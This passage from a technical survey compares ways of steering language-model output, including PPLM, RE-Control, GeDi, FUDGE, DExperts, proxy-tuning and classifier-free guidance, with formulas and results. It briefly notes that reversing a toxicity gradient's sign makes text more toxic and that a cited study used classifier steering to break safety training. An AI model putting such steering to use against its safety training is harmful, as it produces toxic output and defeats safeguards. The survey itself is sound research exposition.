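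The 46.9% topic average for updated activations is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by topic lists 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers, which would make the average 33.8%. Those two entries may be errors for 47% and 58%, which would make it 47.3%. Even the lower average is twice what reranking achieved. With both techniques together, control varied by topic, from 27% for the military to 69% for politics.

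Fluency fell most for sentiment, where the updates alone cut the rating from 3.54 to 2.79. Perplexity did not reflect this loss, moving only from 42.1 to 41.8. Reranking recovered about two thirds of the lost fluency, probably in part because it removes repetitive texts.

In separate comparisons, annotators saw the full version of PPLM next to a rival:

| Rival | On topic: rival | On topic: PPLM | Right sentiment: rival | Right sentiment: PPLM |
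|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 50.0% | 56.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned by reinforcement learning | not tested | not tested | 13.3% | 84.4% |

PPLM did about as well as CTRL, which has almost five times as many parameters and was trained on its labels. CTRL has codes for only five of the seven topics and supplied 20 texts for each, so a gap of six points is weak evidence of a real difference. The two models were almost equally fluent on topics, and CTRL was slightly more fluent on sentiment. Weighted decoding did worse overall but clearly better on legal text (63% against 41%), perhaps because a few legal terms are enough to make a passage sound legal.

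The reinforcement-learning model wrote only positive text, so its score covers half the task. Another table in the paper lists that score as 26.7% instead of 13.3%, still far below PPLM's. PPLM's sentiment score ranges from 61% to 84% across the comparisons, and part of that variation must come from the other texts that annotators saw alongside PPLM's. The percentages are therefore more reliable as rankings within one comparison than as absolute measurements.

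PPLM's sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews, but it steered openings such as "The potato" and "The country" without turning them into film reviews. CTRL's star ratings had failed to do the same with book openings. Krause and colleagues found that PPLM could change the tone when continuing book openings, though it sometimes struggled to continue a long, cheerful opening negatively. The classifier supplies only a direction for the change, and the text still comes from a model trained on many sources. PPLM can also make text less toxic by following the negative gradient of a toxicity classifier, and reversing the sign would make the text more toxic.

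### The price of the backward pass

PPLM is slow because it makes several updates for every token, and each update runs the whole transformer forwards and backwards. Krause and colleagues found that PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token on GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.060 seconds without steering. Their own method, GeDi, was about 30 times faster than PPLM.

Changing only the last activation, just before the model converts it into token scores, saves most of this time because the gradient doesn't have to pass through the transformer's layers. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, edited that vector in BART, a model that reads a text and reproduces it. They wanted to generate test cases for other language systems by adding an attribute, such as a place name, to a text. They kept PPLM's two-part objective of attribute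 score and KL divergence, and took about 100 gradient steps per text. When asked to add a location to a comment about friends who rent bad films, the system produced "Me have a group of lads in Brisbane", which includes a location but is no longer fully grammatical. Madaan and colleagues describe PPLM as editing the last hidden layer, but PPLM actually edits the stored keys and values.

### RE-Control: a classifier that looks ahead

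*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) edits the same vector to make chat assistants more helpful and less harmful. Its method, RE-Control, replaces the attribute model with a value function, a two- or three-layer network that predicts from the current activation how good the finished answer will be.

To train it, the team had the assistant answer many prompts, scored each complete answer with a reward model (a network trained on human preferences) and recorded the activations at every token. Only the finished answer has a score. The value of an earlier state $s_t$ is the expected value of the state that follows:

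$$V(s_t) = \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if the answer } y \text{ to prompt } x \text{ is finished} \\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training on this rule passes information about the final score back to earlier tokens. A value function can therefore assign a low value to a polite opening that is about to lead to dangerous instructions, if similar openings led to low scores in training. PPLM's classifier can't do this because it scores only the text so far plus one token.

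During generation, the program starts with a change $u_t$ of zero and climbs the gradient:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha\,\nabla_{s_t} V(s_t + u_t), \qquad y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(o_t + u_t)\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the last activation, $W$ is the matrix that turns it into token scores, and $y_t$ is the next token. In the experiments, the state $s_t$ is $o_t$.

| | PPLM | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|
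| Source of the gradient | Word list or one-layer classifier | Value function with two or three layers |
| What the score estimates | Attribute of the text up to the next token | Reward of the finished answer |
| What the program changes | Stored keys and values in every layer | Last activation only |
| Path of the gradient | Back through the transformer | Through the value function only |
| Limit on the change | KL penalty and geometric mean | Small steps and few of them |

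The update rule is the same apart from PPLM's rescaling. Kong and colleagues cite PPLM and write that changing activations "has its origins in" plug-and-play text generation.

RE-Control and PPLM differ more than their formulas suggest because they change different activations. RE-Control, as tested, changes only the last activation. Since $W(o_t + u_t) = Wo_t + Wu_t$, this adds a fixed number to each token's score. It leaves the stored keys and values unchanged, so it affects later text only through the choice of token. PPLM's changes also alter how the model processes the earlier text. RE-Control's effect is therefore closer to that of guided decoding, which edits next-token probabilities, although RE-Control finds the edit by gradient ascent in activation space. Kong and colleagues expect that controlling the keys and values as well would improve the results.

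They tested three open models on two human preference datasets, HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, which comes from Reddit. GPT-4 compared each model answer with the one people had preferred in the dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4 favoured the model's answer, and how long the first test took in batches of 32 prompts.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | Llama 3 8B, SHP | Hours, first test |
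|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.6% | 42.3% | 56.3% | 0.60 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3% | 52.6% | 57.0% | 0.65 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 66.0% | 52.3% | 59.6% | 0.69 |
| Guided decoding | 74.6% | 49.6% | 64.0% | 32.13 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 58.0% | 71.0% | 0.85 |
| RE-Control with instruction | 80.3% | 62.6% | 77.0% | 0.93 |

RE-Control's clearest gain over PPLM is speed. It added about 40% to Vicuna's running time and nearly tripled Falcon's, whereas PPLM had multiplied GPT-2's by 52, though the hardware and batch sizes differed. In the first column, RE-Control's lead over guided decoding is only three prompts out of 300. Kong and colleagues suggest that it beats guided decoding because changing activations is more flexible than changing token probabilities, but for the last activation the two are equivalent. The value function's training or the number of tokens each method considers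 could explain the gap just as well.

GPT-4 also judged helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness together, so these figures don't isolate safety. Steering did have the intended effect in one example, where the prompt asked for the easiest way to lie one's way to the top of an organisation. Vicuna listed tactics, whereas the steered model gave none and recommended honesty. RE-Control with an instruction again had the highest win rate in a separate test on harmful questions, which used a value function trained on other data.

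As RE-Control took more steering steps, the reward sometimes rose while the diversity of the text and its similarity to the prompt fell almost to zero. The activation had moved to a point where the value function was wrong, much as PPLM can produce text that its classifier scores wrongly. RE-Control has no KL term to prevent this, so its users must choose the step size and number of steps on a validation set.

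The value function also needs a lot of data. RE-Control used 349,000 SHP prompts to collect it, according to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), which proposes replacing the trained value function with random sampling around the last activation.

### Pref-CTRL: learning from pairs of answers

RE-Control's value function learns from scores for single answers, but HH-RLHF and SHP consist of pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, add two losses to use the pairs:

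$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(V(s^{\text{pref}}) - V(s^{\text{rej}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big(V(s^{\text{gen}}) - V(s^{\text{pref}})\big)^2$$

The three states are the final states of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and an answer the model generated itself, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first loss pushes the values of the preferred and rejected answers apart. The second keeps the value of the model's own answer close to that of the preferred answer, which discourages inflated scores. The update during generation stays the same, with 100 steps per token.

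The table gives win rates with GPT-5.1 as the judge. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, fine-tunes the model itself on the pairs.

| Model and data | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 53.5% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| Hermes 3 8B, SHP | 60.9% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 73.3% | 74.6% | 81.2% |
| Hermes 3 8B, HH-RLHF | 73.1% | 73.6% | 75.8% |

Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in every test, but by at most 1.3 points. The paper marks even the smallest gain, two prompts out of 1,000, as statistically significant. With a Llama model as the judge, the improvement in the first test was larger, from 66.8% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning scored higher in every test when GPT-5.1 was the judge, so these results make a weak case for gradient steering if a developer can train the model. Reranking, which keeps the best of several answers, reached 72.1% in the last test, only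 1.5 points behind Pref-CTRL.

Ashrafi and colleagues don't cite PPLM, but their work is connected to it through RE-Control, which they reproduce and extend. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) does cite PPLM as earlier work. Its method uses Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to each gradient step so that many steps together draw samples from a chosen distribution. The target distribution is derived from reinforcement learning on human feedback. Langevin sampling had also loosely inspired Dathathri and colleagues, but PPLM's update adds no noise and only follows the gradient uphill.

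### Steering with a nonlinear classifier

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so its gradient is the list of weights, whatever the activation. If a program applies such a classifier directly to the activation it edits, following the gradient means adding a fixed vector. PPLM also uses a one-layer classifier, but its direction varies with the context because the gradient passes back through the transformer's nonlinear layers. Making the classifier itself nonlinear also gives a direction that depends on the context, and takes less compute.

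Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, did this with a network of two hidden layers that reads an activation from inside the model and outputs one score per attribute. Their method, K-Steering, moves the activation $h$ to raise the scores of the wanted attributes, $T^+$, and lower those of the unwanted ones, $T^-$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\nabla_h \Big(\operatorname{mean}_{k \in T^-} g_k(h) - \operatorname{mean}_{k \in T^+} g_k(h)\Big)$$

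where $g_k$ is the score for attribute $k$. One classifier thus covers every combination of attributes, and the basic version takes a single step at one layer. Oozeer and colleagues cite PPLM as an early case of control by a small classifier's gradient, but name a 2024 study by Kirch, Field and Casper as their main precursor. That study used nonlinear classifiers to break models' safety training, so the operation serves attackers as well.

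The team tested K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten debating styles in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. A separate classifier on the final layer measured how much more strongly the steered model showed the attributes. In OLMo 2, K-Steering raised the probability of a single tone by 0.37, while a fixed difference-of-means vector raised it by 0.11. For three tones at once, the gains were 0.09 and 0.04. K-Steering had the larger gain in every setting except pairs of tones in Mistral 7B, where it gained 0.09 and the fixed vector gained 0.12.

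The classifier used to measure the results had the same design as the one used for steering, which may have favoured K-Steering. As a check, a language model judged the 15 cases in which the two methods differed most. It rated K-Steering better in ten and the fixed vector better in five. When the team steered every layer instead of one, neither method was clearly better.

Taking more steps helped only if the step size $\alpha$ was small. Control then kept improving up to ten steps, the most that the team tried. With a high $\alpha$, the text soon lost all coherence. Each extra step adds computation, and because good settings had to be searched for, the multi-step version took far more computation to tune than a fixed vector. *ORBIT* (2026) describes the general trade-off that nonlinear classifiers capture more of the structure in the activations but must be trained.

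The classifier's gradient can also be used to remove an attribute in one step, by reversing the part of the activation that lies along the gradient. This suppressed six of the ten debating styles better than removing a fixed direction did, but removing the fixed direction worked at least as well for all six conversational tones.

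## Guided decoding: reweighting the next token with a second model

Guided decoding uses scores from a second model to adjust the base model's next-token probabilities, leaving its weights and activations unchanged. It needs no gradients from the base model, which makes it much faster than PPLM. It can also steer a model available only through an API, as long as the API returns token probabilities. The main difficulty is the number of candidates to score, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

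### Weighted decoding and its cost

The simplest systems give each word a fixed bonus or penalty. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, described a poetry generator in which rules fix the metre and the rhyme words, and a recurrent network fills in the lines. For each word $w$ that the rules allow, the program computes

$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the network's probability for the word. Each $f_i$ is a feature, such as the word's sentiment in a dictionary, whether it is on a list of curse words, or whether it starts with the same consonant sound as the word before. Users set most of the weights $\lambda_i$ with sliders. In one example, increasing positive sentiment and alliteration changed "A lonely part of you and me tonight" to "A lovely dream of you and me tonight". In 71% of 62 trials, users rated at least one adjusted poem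 above the default, though each user had at least five adjusted poems to choose from.

Looking up a word's score takes almost no time, but most of these scores ignore the context. "Lovely" counts as positive even after "not".

*Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2018) replaced the dictionary with trained classifiers that score each candidate word together with the text so far. The aim was to improve writing in general, so the classifiers checked for repetition, contradiction, irrelevance and dull word choice. At each step, the program tries ten likely next words for each of ten partial texts and scores the hundred results. Annotators preferred the resulting fiction to the unaided network's in 47% of comparisons and found it worse in 32%.

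Scoring a hundred candidates is manageable only because the language model has already discarded the rest. A classifier that processes text from left to right needs 20,000 passes per generated token to score a whole vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. A bidirectional classifier such as BERT must also reprocess the earlier text on each pass. Krause and colleagues cite both weighted-decoding systems and set out to eliminate this extra computation.

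### How GeDi scores every token at once

A language model gives probabilities for its whole vocabulary in a single pass. GeDi therefore uses a small language model, the guide, as its classifier. The guide is a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters that Krause and colleagues fine-tuned with two opposite control codes, such as "positive" and "negative". The program runs it on the text so far once under each code, which yields two probabilities for every candidate. Bayes' rule then converts each pair into the probability that the text with that candidate added belongs to the wanted class $c$:

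$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c')^{\alpha/t}}$$

The sum covers the two codes, and $x_{1:t}$ is the text including the candidate. CTRL used the same calculation to find which source a finished text resembles. The program has already computed the probabilities of the earlier tokens, so each step adds only two passes through the guide and some arithmetic. This takes roughly 10,000 times less computation than running a left-to-right classifier on every candidate. The exponent $\alpha/t$, where $\alpha$ is learned, averages the evidence over the length of the text. Without it, the class probability of a long text would usually be close to 0 or 1.

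The program then multiplies the base model's probability by the class probability, raised to a power $\omega$, and rescales:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{\mathrm{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,P(c \mid x_t, x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

A larger $\omega$ steers more strongly. The example below is at the start of a text and uses a three-word vocabulary, equal priors for the two classes, $\alpha = 1$, $\omega = 2$, and a guide trained on film reviews.

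| | good | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Guide, positive code | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Guide, negative code | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the positive class | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Result | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

For "good", the class probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89. Squaring it and multiplying by 0.30 gives 0.237. The same steps give 0.006 for "bad" and 0.050 for "film", and dividing all three by their sum gives the last row.

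The guide's bias towards film reviews doesn't favour "film", because the guide gives the word the same high probability under both codes, which makes the class probability exactly one half. If the program had squared and multiplied only the probabilities under the positive code, "film" would have ranked first at 0.55. But the bias cancels only for what positive and negative reviews have in common. If horror films got mostly bad reviews, the guide would treat "horror" as a negative word in any kind of text.

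The experiments used $\omega = 30$, which is less extreme than it looks because a single token hardly changes an average over a long text. A filter strengthened the steering further. It ranks the candidates by class probability and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined probability under $P_w$ reaches 0.2. It also keeps every candidate with a class probability above 0.8, and it deletes all others. In the example, only "good" would remain, so the filter can delete neutral words as well as unwanted ones.

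The guide also needs special training. Positive and negative reviews share most of their words, so a model can predict reviews well without distinguishing the two kinds sharply. Krause and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_g + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_d, \qquad \mathcal{L}_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\big(c^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_g$ is the usual loss for predicting a text given its code, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ penalises the guide when Bayes' rule assigns a training text to the wrong class. Mixing the two losses made the guide better at classifying text but worse at predicting it. Worse prediction matters less here because the base model generates the text.

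### Sentiment and topic control with GeDi

Krause and colleagues tested GeDi on the 50 book openings that CTRL had tended to turn into product reviews. They trained the guide model with $\lambda = 0.6$ and used it to steer GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters). Each table cell gives the result for positive steering, then negative steering.

| Writer | Positivity (1–5) | Resemblance to a book (1–5) | Looks like a film review |
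|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL with GeDi | 3.65 / 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 | 2% / 7% |
| GPT2-XL with PPLM | 3.53 / 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3% / 2% |
| The guide on its own | 3.36 / 2.15 | 2.92 / 2.68 | 61% / 65% |

Unsteered GPT2-XL scored 3.18 for positivity. GeDi and PPLM raised the score by about the same amount when steering toward positive text, but GeDi lowered it about twice as much as PPLM when steering toward negative text. The last row is the best evidence that the guide's bias toward film reviews cancels. Most of the text the guide generated on its own looked like film reviews, but hardly any did when it steered GPT2-XL.

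A guide trained without the classification loss steered sentiment more strongly, to 3.85 and 1.85, but 16% of its negative texts looked like film reviews. Training with the mixed loss therefore produced text that suited the prompt better, with somewhat weaker control.

GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, about 60% longer than GPT2-XL alone.

Running the guide once for every topic would be slow, so topics need a different set-up. Krause and colleagues began each training text with a code for "true" or "false", followed by the name of a topic. Half the names were correct and half were random. The guide learns whether a word describes a text, so two passes are enough for any number of topics. Annotators rated the relevance of news stories to their topic from 1 to 5. Steering raised the average from 1.95 to 4.41 for business, from 1.31 to 3.81 for sports, from 1.97 to 3.45 for science and technology,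 and from 2.75 to 3.99 for world news. Language quality fell by at most 0.23 on a four-point scale. A classifier found the requested topic in 74% of the texts when the guide was trained with the mixed loss, and in 61% when it was trained without it.

Because the topic is given as an ordinary word, a user can try topics that were not among the guide's training labels. After training on only four topics, the guide also steered GPT2-XL towards "space", "history", "education", "cars" and "climate". The guide had learned what these words mean from GPT-2's original training. CTRL mostly failed the same test. The evidence is samples only, with no measured success rate. The new topics worked well after short, neutral openings and less well after longer ones, and the team tried only single-token topics.

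### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, started from the same rule without GeDi's exponents:

$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

They trained a classifier to estimate the first factor, the probability that the finished text will have attribute $a$ if it begins with $x_{1:i}$. Each opening of a training text is a separate example with the same label as the whole text. For instance, the first three words of a formal letter are labeled as the beginning of a formal letter.

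In principle, GeDi's guide estimates the same quantity. A guide trained on whole reviews gives the probability that a positive review would begin this way, and Bayes' rule turns that into the probability that a review with this beginning is positive. GeDi departs from the rule by averaging over length and using the exponent $\omega$, and Yang and Klein object that it relies on several heuristics. Their own method takes a shortcut by scoring only the base model's 200 most probable candidates with a small, fast recurrent network, so it can never choose a suitable word outside those 200.

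Looking ahead matters most when an early word can make the goal unreachable. In one experiment, the program completed rhyming couplets by Shakespeare. The second line had to follow the metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence, and each requirement had its own classifier. The program added the classifiers' log probabilities to the base model's, an approach that assumes the requirements are independent. One line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed too early, so the program wrote "pretty" first and ended the line with "That's pretty clear".

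FUDGE met all three requirements in 44% of the 154 couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, because the automatic checker rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations.

For topic control, Yang and Klein used PPLM's seven topics and 20 openings. The classifier predicted whether each word on a topic's list would appear later in the text. In a direct comparison, annotators judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE slightly more fluent, at 4.16 against 4.05. PPLM ran without its reranking step, but in its developers' tests that step had raised topic scores by only about five points. FUDGE's texts also contained more related words that were not on the list, averaging 0.59 per text against 0.48. FUDGE produced all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

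The comparison included an older method, weighted decoding, which gives each listed word a fixed bonus. Its texts were on topic 49% of the time but scored only 2.50 for fluency because they often just repeated the list. FUDGE also raises the probability of words that lead towards a listed word. One of its texts about space began with "a mysterious ship" before it reached the listed word "Earth".

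In a third test, on translation from Spanish, the gain was small. The average probability a classifier gave that the English was formal rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and BLEU barely changed. When a separate model rewrote the finished translations in a formal style, that probability reached 0.97, but BLEU fell by more than half because much of the meaning was lost.

### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

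GeDi and FUDGE both compute a class probability. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, left that step out. They fine-tuned one small language model, the expert, on text with the wanted attribute, and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite one. The program works with logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. With $z$ for the base model's logits and $z^+$ and $z^-$ for those of the expert and the anti-expert, it samples from

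$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big) \;\propto\; P\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. When the strength $\alpha$ is 1, each token's probability is multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the expert to its probability under the anti-expert, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. In the film-review example, the ratios are 8 for "good", 1/8 for "bad" and 1 for "film", which gives final probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The shared bias towards films cancels here too.

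GeDi's class probability depends on the earlier text and cannot exceed 1, so once a text is clearly positive, the candidates' scores lie close together. The ratio in DExperts concerns only the next token and has no upper limit, so the push does not weaken as the text becomes more positive. The sampling step limits the damage this could do, because the program first discards tokens to which the base model gives low probability, and the expert cannot restore them.

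For the sentiment test, the base model was GPT-2 Large, and each expert was trained on about 4,000 film reviews. Prompts counted as "neutral" if GPT-2 continued them positively about half the time, and as "negative" if it continued them negatively in all 25 attempts. The table shows the share of positive continuations when the goal was positive text.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
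|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.8 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| DExperts without the expert | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| The expert on its own | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |

The last two rows show why the method needs both models. Without an expert, steering away from negative text does little to produce positive text. The expert alone continues negative prompts positively most often, but it tends to write about films whatever the prompt. The expert's size mattered little, and experts built on the smallest GPT-2 did as well as larger ones on neutral prompts.

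The classifier that judged the results was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the experts, which may have favoured DExperts, but human judgements support the ranking. When the task was to continue a positive prompt negatively, annotators preferred DExperts to unsteered GPT-2, CTRL and PPLM in 62% to 78% of comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment but was less fluent and strayed further from the prompt. PPLM's settings may explain part of its near-failure, since it had worked on the book openings after Krause and colleagues retuned its step size for a larger model.

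Rewriting a given sentence worked less well. For this task, the team replaced the base model with BART, which reproduces its input. When steered towards negativity, the system turned "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" into a sentence about cats that play with "rotten cereal". The experts receive only the output and not the original sentence, so they can push towards a negative word that makes no sense in context.

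Liu and colleagues cite GeDi and FUDGE and conclude that combining the models' predictions directly steers text more effectively than using them to estimate class probabilities. Like Krause and colleagues, they use their method to make text less toxic. They warn that the same technique could generate hateful text; reversing the sign of $\alpha$ is enough to reverse the steering.

### Proxy-tuning: borrowing a small model's training

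The difference between two models' logits can represent the effects of fine-tuning as well as an attribute. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author, Alisa Liu, with DExperts, uses the same formula to transfer these effects from a small model to a large one. The expert is a small chat model, and the anti-expert is the same model before its chat training. The program adds the difference between their logits to the logits of a large model without chat training, with $\alpha = 1$.

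The experiments used Llama 2, an open model family that Meta released in 2023. The expert and anti-expert each had 7 billion parameters, and the base model had 70 billion. All results are percentages.

| Test | 70B, untuned | 7B chat model alone | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
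| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, free answer | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Across these tests and one on toxic text, proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned model and the real chat model. This average overstates the method's benefit. It includes a test where proxy-tuning overshot the chat model, while on arithmetic it closed only 53% of the gap. Much of the gain was also already present in the small model, since the 7B chat model alone closes 76% of the gap by the same calculation.

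The formula can also be written as $z^+ + (z - z^-)$, which starts from the small chat model and adds what a larger pretrained model has learned. This addition helped in all four tests in the table. It usually didn't help with programming, where a 7B model specialised in code did better alone than as the expert for a 13B model.

The changes at individual tokens show what the small model contributes. In arithmetic, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where it writes the result. In answers to misleading questions, the words whose probability rose most came from phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Liu and colleagues conclude that chat training mainly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. Raising $\alpha$ to strengthen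 the steering kept making answers more truthful, but answers were most informative at $\alpha = 0.4$, perhaps because a heavily steered model declines to answer more often.

They also tried the method on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had not released. Its interface returned probabilities for only five tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The test favored the method, because the expert had trained on articles they had retrieved for those same questions.

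Proxy-tuning requires all three models to divide text into the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. Combining Llama 3.1 8B with two 1B models from a different family, OLMo 2, beat both the untuned Llama model and the 1B expert. The paper presents DExperts as an early example of adding and subtracting logits.

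### Classifier-free guidance: one model with and without the prompt

The expert and the anti-expert can be the same model. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) took this idea from image generation. Researchers had first used a separate classifier to make image models follow a caption more closely, then replaced it by running the image model itself with and without the caption.

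For text, the aim is to make a continuation $w$ depend more strongly on a prompt $c$, so the target is $P(w)\,P(c \mid w)^{\gamma}$ with a strength $\gamma$ above 1. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid w)$ is proportional to $P(w \mid c)/P(w)$, and a language model can supply both of these. For each next token $w_i$ after the text $w_{<i}$, this gives

$$\log \hat P(w_i) = \log P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) + \gamma\,\big(\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i}, c) - \log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\big)$$

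This is the DExperts formula with the prompted model as the expert and the unprompted model as both the base model and the anti-expert. When $\gamma = 1$, it is ordinary prompting. Suppose an instruction to be enthusiastic raises the probability of "Wow" from 0.01 to 0.04. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the word's weight before rescaling becomes $0.01 \times 4^{1.5} = 0.08$, so the instruction multiplies it by 8 instead of 4. A user can also replace the unprompted model with one given a "negative prompt", which describes what the text should move away from.

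The method needs no extra training, but it nearly doubles the computation. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it raised the accuracy of the first LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. But every LLaMA model became worse at trivia questions, and the smallest dropped from 56.0% to 52.7%. In a blind test of a chat assistant with a negative prompt, people preferred the guided answers 75% of the time. On arithmetic problems solved step by step, mild guidance improved accuracy and strong guidance reduced it, although more answers had the right format.

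### Shifting logits without a guide

The numbers added to the logits need not come from a language model. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain them by adding an optimised vector to the last activation, just before the model computes its logits. Other methods have returned to scoring words directly, as *Hafez* did.

In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) raised the score of each word according to how similar its word vector is to that of a chosen keyword. If the keyword is "ocean", "wave" also gets a bonus. The bonus grows as the text approaches its maximum length, and at the end the program forces in any missing keyword, which guarantees that it appears. Neither PPLM nor GeDi can guarantee this, and Pascual and colleagues point out that both of these supposedly plug-and-play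 methods need a trained classifier.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) presents SWAI, a method that takes its token scores from labelled text. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in text with the wanted attribute and in other text, then computes the log odds ratio. It divides this by the standard error so that rare tokens don't get high scores by chance. At each step, it adds a fixed number to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among the base model's most probable candidates. The best value for reading level was 1.5, which multiplies a token's probability by about 4.5 before rescaling.

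The paper cites GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, and compares SWAI with GeDi and DExperts on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged whether each text had the requested reading level or degree of politeness, with three options for each.

| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Perplexity, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 37.1% | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 15.6 |
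| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% | 25.9 |

SWAI's lead on reading level probably overstates its advantage. The Llama model had no instruction training, which puts prompting at a disadvantage. For DExperts, the statistic that measures agreement between requested and judged levels is exactly zero. It takes that value when every request or every verdict is the same, so there may have been an error in the set-up. GeDi and DExperts also work by contrasting two opposites, so they don't naturally fit a scale with a middle level. On politeness, DExperts came within nine points of SWAI and had much lower perplexity.

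## The target distribution shared by guided decoding and preference training

Guided decoding multiplies a base model's probabilities by an attribute score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a base model into a chat assistant, changes the model's weights instead, but its target distribution has the same form.

### The optimum of RLHF

In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers to a prompt. A reward model learns from these choices to score any answer. A training algorithm such as PPO then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

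Let $r(x)$ be the reward for a text $x$, $p$ the base model's distribution and $q$ the distribution of the model in training. Training maximises

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[r(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In their 2022 paper on KL penalties, Korbak and colleagues point out what happens without it. The best $q$ then puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

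For a positive $\beta$, the best $q$ is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)} + \beta \log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The terms containing $p$ cancel:

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

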